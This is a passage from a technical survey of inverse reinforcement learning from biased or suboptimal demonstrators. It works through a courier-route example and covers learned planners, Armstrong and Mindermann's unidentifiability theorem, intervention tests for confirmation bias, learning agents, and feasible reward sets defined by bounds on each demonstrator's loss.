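H(R) is the observer's uncertainty about the reward before seeing the policy, and H(R | π) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the four values of w are equally likely, the optimal rider's policy conveys 0 bits and the Boltzmann-rational rider's conveys all 2 bits. Chan and colleagues prove that the same contrast can occur with one state, two actions and any number of possible rewards.

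They also simulated biases by altering parts of the calculation an optimal agent uses to evaluate actions. An optimist, for example, overestimates the probability of good outcomes, and a myopic agent looks only a few steps ahead. In small random environments, every bias had at least one setting that made inference more accurate than rational behaviour did, except a bias based on prospect theory, which distorts the size of gains and losses.

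The clearest example is a driving simulation in which a driver wants to merge between two slower cars and an observer tries to infer which of four possible weights she places on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four weights, while one who plans only three steps ahead goes off the road to overtake if she cares enough about speed. Identifying the weight takes 1.386 nats of information. The far-sighted driver revealed 0.004 nats and the short-sighted driver 0.696.

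This advantage depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues treated biased agents as Boltzmann-rational, the inferred rewards were sometimes worse than the observer's prior. A model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better. All their demonstrators were simulated, so the researchers could give the observer the right model, but with real people they would first have to find out which biases those people have.

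### Learning the planner from data

One response is to learn the planner, the demonstrator's whole procedure for turning a reward function into a policy, including its errors. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) represents the planner as a neural network that takes an environment and a reward function and returns a policy. When the rewards are known, an algorithm can adjust the network's parameters to fit the demonstrator's policies. With the parameters fixed, it can instead adjust the rewards until the network's output matches the recorded behaviour.

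Both of their algorithms assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. One also assumes that the observer knows the demonstrator's rewards in some tasks. It learns the planner from those tasks and then infers the rewards in the rest. The other doesn't need any known rewards, but assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, and then adjusts the planner and rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

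Shah and colleagues tested these algorithms on 12 simulated demonstrators in grid worlds. One was optimal and five had biases such as overconfidence, short-sightedness or hyperbolic discounting. The other six were noisy versions of the same agents. The score is the share of the maximum true reward that a planner earned by optimising the inferred one, averaged over all the demonstrators:

| Treatment of the demonstrator's planner | Average score |
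|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned together with the rewards, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Learned together with the rewards, without that start | 2.6% |

Learning the planner thus worked better than making either of the usual assumptions. But all these methods used a neural network that only approximates planning, which lowered their scores. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1%, while the learned planners scored between 86% and 89%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. Their full results support that conclusion for demonstrators without noise, for which the exact algorithm did better even when they were biased. With the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, however, the exact algorithm modelled the wrong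 behaviour and scored only 8.7%, compared with 91.4% for the planner learned from known rewards.

The planner that did not start near optimal failed for a different reason. In altered grids, it predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions correctly 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the planner that did start near optimal, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless.

### Any reward fits any policy

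In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) define a planner as a function p from reward functions to policies, and call a pair (p, R) compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem states that for every policy π and reward function R, there is a planner p such that (p, R) is compatible with π. To prove it, they let p be the planner that returns π whatever the reward function.

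Suppose that the rider takes B on every trip. At least four explanations fit:

| Planner | R(A) | R(B) | Best route for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best route | −16 | −14 | B |
| Takes B whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Takes the worst route | 16 | 14 | A |
| Takes the best route, but thinks A is 6 minutes longer than it is | −10 | −14 | A |

The top row describes a competent rider with w = 6. Changing the sign of both her rewards and her aim gives the rider who takes the worst route. The bottom row has the true reward function, with w = 0. All four predict B every time, but they imply different ways to help her.

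More data would not identify her reward, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows both the policy and the environment perfectly. Watching her in other environments may not help either, since an arbitrary planner can produce whatever she does there. Asking her is not enough by itself, because an answer such as "I don't mind the market" is more behaviour that a planner could produce under any reward. The observer also has to assume that she tells the truth.

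Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that, if every reward function remains possible, any policy an assistant adopts could lose at least half as much reward as the worst mistake available. For example, with two routes and rewards between −1 and 1, the worst mistake loses 2. Choosing by coin toss risks an expected loss of 1, and no other rule can guarantee a smaller one.

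### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. It seems natural to do the same here, since a rider who tries to get everything wrong sounds like a contrived explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Their argument runs as follows:

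1. Any compatible pair already contains the policy, because a program can apply the planner to the reward and obtain it.
2. A few more lines of code turn the policy into a planner that returns it whatever the reward. Call this planner p_π and pair it with a reward of zero.
3. If c is the length of those extra lines, then K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c for every compatible pair (p, R), including the simplest.
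4. Two minus signs turn any pair (p, R) into one with the opposite reward and a planner that reverses its aim. This also changes the length by at most c.

The pair with no preferences is therefore among the simplest explanations of anyone's behaviour. Another is a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward, paired with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.

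Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any explanation most people would accept is considerably longer than these. It would have to specify the strength of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle questions on which people disagree. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same actions differently, and people shown a well-known decision puzzle disagreed about which answer was rational. If the conjecture is right, a prior that favours short explanations could make an acceptable one much less likely than the others. For example, if each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely.

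The result on opposite rewards does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the true pair were as short as any other, its negative would be almost as short. If the observer gives R and −R equal probability, their average is zero everywhere, so all actions are equally good for a planner that maximises the average reward.

A more promising objection is to the definition of complexity. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which the few operations they use are short, and admit that what makes a language reasonable is an open question. But someone designing a language to favour the true pair would already have to know which pair is true. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures that count running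 time as well as length. Under these measures, the pair with zero reward remains among the simplest, because its planner only has to run the policy.

### Assumptions that break the tie

People often agree in their judgements of what others want and what mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which goals are plausible and which ways of pursuing them are reasonable. The result is therefore a reason to state such assumptions openly, not to give up on IRL.

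Near-optimality is one such assumption. It excludes a rider who tries to take the worst route, and it accounts for most of the difference between 2.6% and 86.4% in the grid worlds. But it has to be true of the observed behaviour. If the rider takes B every day because of a mistake, an observer who assumes she is nearly optimal will infer a w of about 4 or more.

Another option is to use tasks with known rewards, as Reddy and colleagues also did to estimate false beliefs. Suppose the observer asks the rider to make a delivery elsewhere, by one of two roads that avoid the market and take 10 and 14 minutes. If she takes the shorter road, she is not trying to waste time. An observer who assumes that she plans in the same way everywhere can then reject the explanation with reversed aims. The test cannot distinguish a rider with w = 6 from one who overestimates the length of A, since both would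 take the shorter road. It also requires the normative assumption that she wants to arrive sooner. Shah and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that a person plans in the same way across tasks, because people may have different biases in different kinds of task.

An observer could also look at how the demonstrator reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who calls her opponent's bet. She may want to win money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by losing, and in this situation the two rewards are exact opposites. If she calls because she estimates from the cards that her chance of winning exceeds one half, she seems to want the money. If she calls because his confident manner makes her think she will probably lose, she seems to want him to win. If the demonstrator were a computer program, an observer might see this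 difference in the code, provided that the variable names mean what they appear to mean. For a person, the observer would first have to work out what her brain activity represents.

### Testing for bias by intervening

Changing what happens to the demonstrator can help distinguish some explanations of their behaviour that passive observation cannot tell apart. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. She uses Thompson sampling, which means she draws a plausible success rate for each option from her current beliefs and takes the option with the highest draw. The observer sees her choices but not their results.

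Suppose first that she misperceives results in a fixed way, registering a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v. An option with a true success rate of μ then seems to her to have the rate

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

Biechy and colleagues prove that her choices have the same probabilities as those of an unbiased user for whom ν is the true rate. If route A is on time on 90% of days and route B on 70%, a rider who overlooks half of her successes behaves as if the rates were 45% and 35%. A rider who always mistakes successes for failures and vice versa behaves as if they were 10% and 30%, and will come to prefer B. An observer who sees only the choices cannot tell either rider from an unbiased one in a city where those are the true rates. When u is larger than v, the better route still seems better to her, so the observer can infer which route is best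 but not how good each one is.

Confirmation bias works differently, because it depends on what the user already believes. In the model, the more certain she is that an option is good, the less likely she is to register its failures. For some initial beliefs, she has a positive probability of choosing a worse option forever. In one simulation, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones after 1,000 choices.

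The proposed test makes an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user learns from the failures and leaves the option, while a user with confirmation bias explains them away and stays with it. In simulations, 16 forced choices with forced failures were enough to separate the two types well, far fewer than the 260 that the theory guarantees are enough. A gentler version leaves the user free to choose and intervenes only when she picks the option being tested. It took 27 rounds, but unbiased users had 9.6 forced failures on average instead of 16.1.

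The test can't detect a fixed misperception with v = 0, and Biechy and colleagues leave the case of v > 0 open. They also do not know whether passive observation could ever reveal confirmation bias. Even 16 failures in a row would drive many real users away. The researchers call for a strict ban on fabricating outcomes and write that safe evaluations must rely on consent, low stakes and counter-evidence that people can verify. The test does not get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because it compares two specified models of a user who wants to succeed, so it assumes the goal and tests only the bias.

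### Demonstrators who are still learning

A new rider who tries both routes in her first week makes mistakes that soon disappear. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) proposed inferring an agent's reward from such changes. Their observer assumes that the agent's policy improves over time and looks for the reward under which it does. Their methods build on entropy-regularised policy iteration, in which an agent repeatedly evaluates its policy and shifts probability towards the actions that did better. By optimising the recovered reward, the observer could outperform the agent it had watched, in both discrete and continuous tasks.

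Later work makes more specific assumptions about how the agent learns. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer receives the parameters of a series of policies, along with trajectories from each, and looks for a reward that explains every step from one policy to the next. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) requires only trajectories, but assumes that the agent follows the gradient of its expected return with a small, known learning rate η:

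θ_new = θ + η · ∂J/∂θ.

For the rider, let the probability of A be p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The gradient is then (4 − w)p(1 − p). Suppose she starts at 50% and one update takes her to 60%, so θ rises from 0 to 0.405. If η is 0.4, the observer gets 0.405 = 0.1(4 − w), and w is close to 0. The strict optimality model would give w = 4, because she used both routes. But an observer who wrongly believes that η is 0.2 gets a w of about −4. The learning rate causes the same difficulty as β did, since a fast learner with a weak preference can change as much as a slow learner with a strong one.

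Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can guarantee with weaker assumptions. They first consider a no-regret learner, for whom

max Σ R(a) − Σ R(aₜ) ≤ f(T).

The sums run over T steps, the maximum is over single actions a, and f grows more slowly than T. The left side is the regret, the amount the rider has lost by not taking the best action from the start. If she takes B on 10 of her first 100 trips and 100 of her first 10,000, her regret is 40 minutes after 100 trips and 400 minutes after 10,000. Her average loss falls from 0.4 minutes per trip to 0.04.

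To find the best action, the observer can predict a reward of 1 for the learner's last action and 0 for every other action. Someone who acts on these predictions copies the learner one step behind. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the copier's total loss is at most 1 + f(T). For environments with several states, Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the bound |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states.

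The observer cannot guarantee more than this. A rider who takes A on every trip has no regret whether w is 0 or 4. Whatever the observer predicts, the error is at least 2 per trip for one of those values, so the total over T trips can reach 2T. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that, for a no-regret learner, the total error in the reward grows in proportion to T in the worst case, whatever method the observer uses. Knowing only the best action is of little use once the city closes route A and the rider has to choose between B and D. The result assumes only that the learner has no regret, so it does not rule out learning more from one whose method is known, such as the rider who follows a gradient.

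Their other learner chooses Boltzmann-rationally according to her current estimate of the rewards, R̂ₜ, which approaches the truth:

Σ max |R̂ₜ(a) − R(a)| ≤ f(T).

Here the maximum is over actions, and f(T) grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1. This learner never stops making mistakes, so she keeps providing evidence about how much worse the other actions are. The observer counts how often she has taken each action and finds the rewards that would produce those proportions. With two routes, this is the same log-odds calculation that gave w for the record of seven trips on A and three on B.

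Suppose the rider, with w = 0 and β = 0.5, at first thinks both routes take equally long and chooses by coin toss for 20 trips. She then learns the true times and takes A on 88% of trips. After 100 trips, she has taken A on about 80%, and the observer estimates that w is 1.2. After 1,000 trips, the share is about 87% and the estimate is 0.1, because the early mistakes are now a small part of the record.

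Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if f(T) grows like √T, then with high probability the observer's total error grows no faster than √(T log T), so the average error per step approaches zero. The bound holds only after the learner has tried every action. The observer also needs to know β and to fix the average of the rewards, since choices depend only on the differences between rewards. The bound is weak if some action is very rare, as it would be for the rider at β = 2, who would take B only about once in 3,000 trips.

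In environments with several states, a similar bound holds for the Q-function, with more weight on states that the learner visits often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some method can also limit the total Kullback–Leibler divergence between the Boltzmann policies for the predicted and true rewards. They expect a bound of order β√(|A|T) for a single state with |A| actions, and of order β√T times a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions for several states. These bounds would also limit the loss from acting on the predictions if they hold, but both conjectures remain open.

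These guarantees for the Boltzmann learner depend on her estimates approaching the truth. A rider with confirmation bias may instead settle permanently on the slower route. An observer who assumes her early mistakes will fade then becomes more confident in the wrong reward with every trip.

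## Bounding how much the demonstrator loses

An observer who cannot say how a rider goes wrong may still have some idea of how much it costs her. Her employer might know, for example, that no courier who wastes more than a minute or two per trip keeps the job. The observer can then do without a probabilistic model of mistakes. They state the largest suboptimality gap U that the demonstrator may have, and keep every reward function R for which

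J\*(R) − J_E(R) ≤ U.

Here J\*(R) is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve under R, and J_E(R) is the return of the demonstrator's policy. With U = 0, the result is the feasible reward set of an optimal demonstrator. A larger U allows more reward functions.

### An interval for w

In the record of seven trips on A and three on B, the loss depends on which route is really better. If w is below 4, each of the three trips on B loses 4 − w minutes. If w is above 4, each of the seven trips on A loses w − 4. The average loss per trip is therefore 0.3(4 − w) in the first case and 0.7(w − 4) in the second. With U = 1.2, the first expression requires w ≥ 0 and the second requires w ≤ 5.71. Other bounds give other intervals:

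| Largest average loss allowed (minutes) | Lowest w | Highest w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 4.86 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 5.71 |
| 2.4 | −4 | 7.43 |

Her true w is 0 and her true loss is 1.2 minutes, so the interval in the third row only just includes the true w. A bound of 0.6 excludes it, and a bound of 0 gives the wrong answer of 4 again. A bound that is too loose widens the interval but never makes it exclude the true w. In contrast, an error in the rationality parameter β moves the estimate whether β is too high or too low.

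Suppose a second rider has the same w, always takes A, and loses at most 0.5 minutes per trip. She loses nothing if w is below 4 and w − 4 minutes if w is above 4, so w can be at most 4.5. Both riders' bounds hold only for w between 0 and 4.5.

The method also works when the demonstrator makes the same mistake most of the time. If the first rider had taken B on seven trips and A on three, her true loss would have been 2.8 minutes. Using 2.8 minutes as the bound puts w between 0 and 13.3. This interval is wide, but it contains the true value, whereas Boltzmann rationality with a single β puts w above 4 for every β.

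The observer needs a lower bound on the loss, as well as an upper bound, to rule out the possibility that the demonstrator made no mistakes. *Reward Compatibility* covers demonstrators whose loss lies in a known range from L to U. If the original rider loses between 1 and 1.2 minutes, w is either between 0 and 0.67 or between 5.43 and 5.71. She takes B too often if w is in the lower range and A too often if it is in the upper range. The second rider's limit of 4.5 rules out the upper range, leaving a narrow interval that includes the true value.

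### Writing the set as linear constraints

In a task with many states, an observer cannot work out the loss by hand for each reward function. Kim and colleagues avoid this by adding an unknown value v(s) for each state. A reward function belongs to the set if some choice of these values satisfies

v(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)v(s′) for every state and action,

(1 − γ) Σ μ(s)v(s) − Σ d_k(s, a)R(s, a) ≤ U_k for every demonstrator k,

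R(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action, and Σ R(s, a) = 1.

The first constraint makes v(s) at least as large as the value of any action in state s. Any v that satisfies it is therefore at least the best attainable return in every state, and the smallest such v is the optimal value function, V\*.

The second constraint compares that return with the demonstrator's. The starting distribution μ weights the values of the states in which an episode may begin. The occupancy measure d_k gives the demonstrator's return, and the factor (1 − γ) puts both returns on the same scale. Since v cannot underestimate the best return, no reward function that violates the bound can satisfy both constraints, while any that respects it satisfies them with v = V\*. The same v works for all demonstrators because the best return depends on the reward function, not on the demonstrator.

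The last line fixes the scale. If every reward were ten times larger, every loss would be ten times larger too, so a bound has no meaning until the rewards have a unit. In the rider's case the minute is the unit, and her constraints are

v ≥ −10 − w, v ≥ −14, and v + 11.2 + 0.7w ≤ 1.2.

The first two constraints come from the two routes. In the third, −11.2 − 0.7w is her average return. Eliminating v gives 0 ≤ w ≤ 5.71 again. All the constraints are linear, so standard software can find the smallest or largest feasible w without listing the values in between. A lower bound on the loss does not fit this linear form, because it can split the set of feasible w in two.

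Computing the set is easier than learning it from data. *Reward Compatibility* proves that, in the worst case, any algorithm that reliably estimates the whole set needs at least as many samples of the demonstrator's choices as there are states. This holds even if a few known features determine both the rewards and the transitions. The paper instead proposes testing one reward function at a time and measuring how far the loss it implies lies outside the allowed range.

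In one example, a person chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. Two candidate reward functions both give the cake 1 and the soup 0, but the first gives the muffin 0.99 and the second gives it 0. If the observer assumes that the person is optimal, the feasible set excludes both candidates. But the person loses only 0.01 under the first and 1 under the second, so the first is much closer to fitting the choice.

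To compute such a loss from data, the algorithm explores the environment to estimate the best return, then subtracts the candidate reward averaged over the demonstrator's trajectories. With linear features, the amount of exploration depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. The observer then accepts every candidate that misses the allowed range by less than some threshold, which the observer has to choose in addition to U. For the rider with U = 0.6, a threshold of 0.6 would readmit w = 0, as would raising U to 1.2.

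### Adding worse demonstrators to an optimal one

Racing teams have data from test drivers and trainees as well as professionals. In *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Poiani, Curti and colleagues study what such weaker demonstrators contribute. They assume that one demonstrator is optimal and that the observer knows an upper bound on how much each of the others loses from any starting state.

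An optimal demonstrator's record contains no information about how bad the alternatives are. If a rider rightly takes A every day, every w up to 4 is feasible, even −100, which would mean that she likes the market very much. If a trainee also takes B every day and loses at most 5 minutes per trip, then 4 − w ≤ 5, so w is at least −1. Together, the two records limit w to the interval from −1 to 4.

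In the paper's example, two actions have rewards between 0 and 1. The optimal demonstrator takes the first action and the weaker demonstrator takes the second. From the optimal demonstrator alone, the observer knows only that the first reward is at least as large as the second. If the observer also knows that the weaker demonstrator loses at most 0.5, the rewards can differ by at most 0.5, which rules out a quarter of the remaining reward pairs.

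A weaker demonstrator is informative only if she does something that the optimal one does not, and only if her bound is tight enough. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1/(1 − γ), so a bound of that size excludes nothing. Poiani and colleagues derive bounds for three kinds of demonstrator without knowing the reward:

- If she plans optimally but with a discount factor γ′ instead of γ, she loses at most 2|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)).
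- If she plans optimally for transition probabilities P′ instead of P, she loses at most 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest total difference between P′ and P for any state and action.
- If her action probabilities differ from the optimal demonstrator's by a total of at most x in every state, she loses at most x/(1 − γ).

The first two bounds cover short-sightedness and false beliefs without a model of how either affects the demonstrator's choices, but they are often too loose to help. With γ = 0.9, the largest possible loss is 10. A demonstrator with γ′ = 0.8 has a bound of exactly 10, so her record adds nothing, while one with γ′ = 0.89 has a bound of about 1.8. The bound for false beliefs is 180 times the total difference in probabilities, so it helps only if that difference is below about 0.06. The third bound is tighter, at 1 for x = 0.1, but the observer must already know the optimal policy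 to calculate x.

The smaller set also takes more data to estimate. Poiani and colleagues study an observer who can sample the environment and every demonstrator's choice in any state. They prove that, in the worst case, adding weaker demonstrators never makes the set easier to estimate, and can make it much harder if those demonstrators take some actions very rarely.

### Without an optimal demonstrator

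Kim and colleagues assume several demonstrators, none of them optimal, who share a reward function. They bound how much each demonstrator loses and keep the reward functions that satisfy all the bounds. They aim to recover reward functions under which the truly optimal policy is optimal, even though nobody has demonstrated it.

Their results assume that no bound excludes any of the reward functions they aim to recover. The rider with a bound of 0.6 violates this consistency assumption if those functions include w = 0. When the assumption holds, adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but cannot enlarge it or remove a target reward.

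They measure the remaining error by the worst case:

Gap = max [ J\*(R) − J_R(π\*) ],

where the maximum is over the reward functions still in the set and J_R(π\*) is the return of the truly optimal policy under R. For the rider, that policy is always to take A. With the first rider alone, w can be as high as 5.71, at which always taking A loses 1.71 minutes, so the gap is 1.71. With the second rider it falls to 0.5.

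Adding a demonstrator shrinks the set of reward functions if and only if the bound on her loss is smaller than her largest loss under any reward function in the current set. Before the second rider joins, her largest loss is 1.71 minutes, so her bound of 0.5 minutes shrinks the set. A bound of 2 minutes would have had no effect.

Kim and colleagues also give a condition that is easier to check. Let α be the share of the new demonstrator's occupancy that falls on state-action pairs no earlier demonstrator visited, and let n be the number of pairs that they did visit. The set shrinks if

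U < α/n.

The proof uses a reward function that gives 1/n to each of the n pairs already visited and 0 to the rest. All earlier demonstrators are optimal under it, so it is in the set, but the newcomer loses α/n because she spends a fraction α of her time on other pairs. The condition is hard to meet. If earlier demonstrators visited 100 pairs and the newcomer spends 20% of her time elsewhere, her bound must be below 0.002, on a scale where no loss exceeds 1. A larger bound may still shrink the set, but this condition does not guarantee it.

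### Two ways to limit the error

The first guarantee applies when the demonstrators, taken together, come close to optimal behaviour. The observer may mix their occupancy measures in any proportions to get an occupancy d, and mix their bounds in the same proportions to get U. Then

Gap ≤ ‖d − d\*‖₁ + U,

where d\* is the occupancy of the optimal policy and ‖d − d\*‖₁ adds up the absolute differences over all pairs. The argument has two steps. Under any reward function in the set, the mixture loses at most U, because it loses the average of what its members lose. The returns of the mixture and the optimal policy then differ by at most ‖d − d\*‖₁, because no reward exceeds 1. The second rider always takes A, so her distance from the optimal policy is zero and the guarantee is 0.5 minutes, which is exactly the gap.

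The second guarantee does not require a near-optimal demonstrator. Suppose a rider always takes B and loses at most 4 minutes per trip. The observer knows that w is 0 but not how much she would enjoy a path through the park. B is worth −14, so no route can be worth more than −10, because otherwise she would lose more than 4 minutes by taking B. A is worth −10, so the park path is no better than A, and A is a best route even though no one in the record has taken it.

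In general, take any reward function R̃ under which the optimal policy loses more than δ. The guarantee requires a demonstrator k and a second reward function R′, under which the optimal policy really is optimal, with two properties:

1. Under R′, demonstrator k loses between U_k − δ and U_k, so she has used up almost all of her allowance.
2. Changing the reward from R′ to R̃ raises the optimal policy's return by more than it raises hers.

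Her loss under R̃ is the optimal policy's loss plus her shortfall relative to that policy. The first part exceeds δ and the second is at least U_k − δ, so the total exceeds U_k and R̃ is not in the set. If every such R̃ has a matching k and R′, the gap is at most δ. Kim and colleagues show that finitely many demonstrators are enough under a slightly stronger condition.

The second property excludes a common case. With only routes A and B, raising w above 4 makes the optimal rider's trips on A worse and leaves the value of B unchanged. This reduces the optimal policy's advantage over a rider who always takes B, so the condition fails. Knowing that she loses at most 4 minutes leaves every w from 0 upwards in the set. With only an upper bound on their loss, bad demonstrators can show that a third option is unattractive, but not that their own habit is a mistake. A lower bound can show that the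 habit is a mistake: if the observer knows that she loses at least 1 minute, then 4 − w ≥ 1, and w lies between 0 and 3.

Even a gap of zero only ensures that w is at most 4, so the recovered reward may still lead to a bad choice of route once route C opens.

### When likelihood and rankings go wrong

Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which two other approaches still have a large error even when the first guarantee is arbitrarily small. For maximum-entropy IRL, which finds the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable, they use one careful demonstrator who nearly always takes the better of two actions and many bad ones who always take the worse.

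Suppose that the rewards of the two actions add up to 1. The careful demonstrator chooses the better action 95% of the time and has a bound of 0.05. The two bad demonstrators have a bound of 1, which excludes no rewards, so they have no effect on the feasible set. That set allows the worse action to be ahead by at most 0.053. Maximum-entropy IRL with β = 1 for everyone puts the worse action ahead by 0.77, because two of the three demonstrators chose it and their choices count as evidence in the likelihood.

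The size of the problem depends on β. If the observer gives the careful demonstrator a β of 10 and each bad one a β of 0.1, it takes more than 90 bad demonstrators to make the observer rank the worse action higher. Kim and colleagues fix each β in advance from the declared bound, and in their proof they add as many bad demonstrators as necessary. The proof does not cover methods such as IRLEED, which estimate each demonstrator's precision from the data.

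The example for ranking methods, which fit a reward to judgements that one demonstration is better than another, has three actions. A good demonstrator always takes the best action, two middling ones nearly always take the second, and a bad one takes the third. The observer learns only that the good demonstrator and the two middling ones are each better than the bad one. Two of these three comparisons favour the second action, so the method gives it all the reward and the best action none. If the observer could also compare the good demonstrator with the middling ones, the method would give all the reward to the best action. The example therefore depends on missing comparisons, which are plausible when demonstrators specialise in different tasks.

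### Choosing one reward function

A planner needs a single reward function, and the feasible set always includes useless ones, such as a constant reward. Kim and colleagues choose the reward function that maximises

Σ R(s, a) [ d̄(s, a) − d_base(s, a) ],

where d̄ is the demonstrators' average occupancy and d_base is that of a baseline policy that the observer believes to be much worse. If no natural baseline exists, they suggest one that acts at random. A constant reward scores zero on this measure, so it loses to any reward function that separates the demonstrators from the baseline.

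The two riders take A on 85% of trips on average, and a coin-tossing baseline takes it on 50%. The difference in return is 0.35(4 − w), which is largest at the smallest feasible w. The method therefore picks w = 0, which matches the true value only because the bound of 1.2 is exact. With a bound of 1.5 it would pick −1. A linear objective is maximized at the edge of the feasible set, so any slack in the bound directly shifts the estimate. The middle of the interval from 0 to 4.5 is 2.25, which is further from the truth here but would move less if the first rider's bound changed.

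Kim and colleagues also propose requiring any action that no demonstrator took to be worse than the best action in its state by at least a fixed margin, so that a planner has no reason to try it. This reduces the ambiguity by assuming that the demonstrators, between them, have already found everything worth doing. In the original example, the constraint would count against A if both riders had only taken B.

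### Experiments with portals and arithmetic

The first experiment uses a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals, each of which takes an agent from its entrance to an exit elsewhere. An optimal agent knows how to use all of them. A demonstrator who does not know a portal ignores it and otherwise takes the best route. Kim and colleagues recorded 100 trajectories of 40 steps from each demonstrator and repeated the experiment on 20 random maps. They set every bound to 0.1 and, for maximum-entropy IRL, every β to 1.

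In one case, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to the twentieth, who was optimal. In the other case, each demonstrator knew a single portal that no one else did, so the group's coverage increased but nobody in it was good. The error is the loss of the optimal policy under the recovered reward:

| Demonstrators | Method | Error with 1 | Error with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
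| Increasingly skilled | Bounds | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Bounds | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the second case, twenty poor demonstrators were enough for the method with bounds to recover a reward function under which the truly optimal policy was nearly optimal, while maximum-entropy IRL hardly improved. However, the method with bounds was already ahead with one demonstrator, when there was nothing to combine, so some of its advantage may come from its rule for choosing a reward function, which uses a baseline policy that maximum-entropy IRL does not have. The error measure is also one-sided, because a constant reward would have zero error. It would be more informative to test how well a planner that optimises the recovered reward does under the true one.

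For larger problems, neural networks replace the tables of rewards and values, and penalties replace the strict constraints. The training objective favours a wide difference between the demonstrators and the baseline, and penalises any demonstrator's loss beyond her bound. It also penalises values that are too low for the recorded transitions, but this penalty doesn't cover actions missing from the data.

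Kim and colleagues tested this version on a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with arithmetic questions. Each question requires a chain of one to five calls to tools that add, subtract, multiply, divide or raise to a power. Each of five artificial demonstrators knows one tool and writes "unknown" wherever the solution needs another. After training on 2,000 questions, the model had to score the correct solution higher than one with a single wrong tool.

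Averaged over one to five demonstrators, the model trained with bounds preferred the correct solution 70.2% of the time. This rate rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five. The model trained with maximum entropy preferred the correct solution 32.3% of the time, worse than guessing. Most of the tool calls it had learned from were placeholders.

The comparison again favours the method with a baseline. The baseline solution in this experiment is all placeholders, so subtracting it removes much of the credit that the demonstrators' mistakes would otherwise receive. A real group of human raters would not make one recognisable mistake that an engineer could put into a baseline.

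### Where the bound comes from

This approach depends on U, but a loss is only defined relative to a reward function. The rider loses an average of 1.2 minutes on her three trips on B if w is 0, but only 0.3 if w is 3. An observer who could calculate her loss exactly would already know w. A bound is realistic when a general result gives the number, as in the three cases from Poiani and colleagues, or when someone can judge performance without being able to say what it consists of. A coach, for example, might know that a driver is nearly as good as the champion.

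When an observer has neither, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning the bounds by starting with mild values and gradually lowering them while watching performance on held-out data and the penalties for violated constraints. They call this a heuristic and list the need for known bounds as a limitation.

A bound can be too tight without ruling out every value of w. If the observer lowers the first rider's bound from 1.2 to 0, the true value, w = 0, is excluded at once, but w = 4 satisfies every bound in that range. More varied data help only a little. Suppose that she also takes the market route on seven trips out of ten for the second customer, for whom the main road takes 16 minutes. Her true average loss there is 1.8 minutes. If both customers' trips share one bound, w = 0 is excluded once the bound falls below 1.8, but the set does not become empty until the bound falls below 0.42, when the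 last remaining value, about 4.6, is excluded.

Performance on held-out data is a better guide, but only if it measures more than how well the reward predicts the demonstrator's choices. An observer who cares more about including the truth than about precision should therefore choose a bound that is clearly too large and accept a wide interval.

### Acceptable instead of nearly optimal

A related approach considers only what the demonstrator would accept, which avoids stating a bound. The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1956 that people facing hard decisions often settle for an option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to demonstrations by assuming that each recorded trajectory has a cost below some threshold that the demonstrator would tolerate. The thresholds are unknown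 and may vary between demonstrations, for example with tiredness or the weather.

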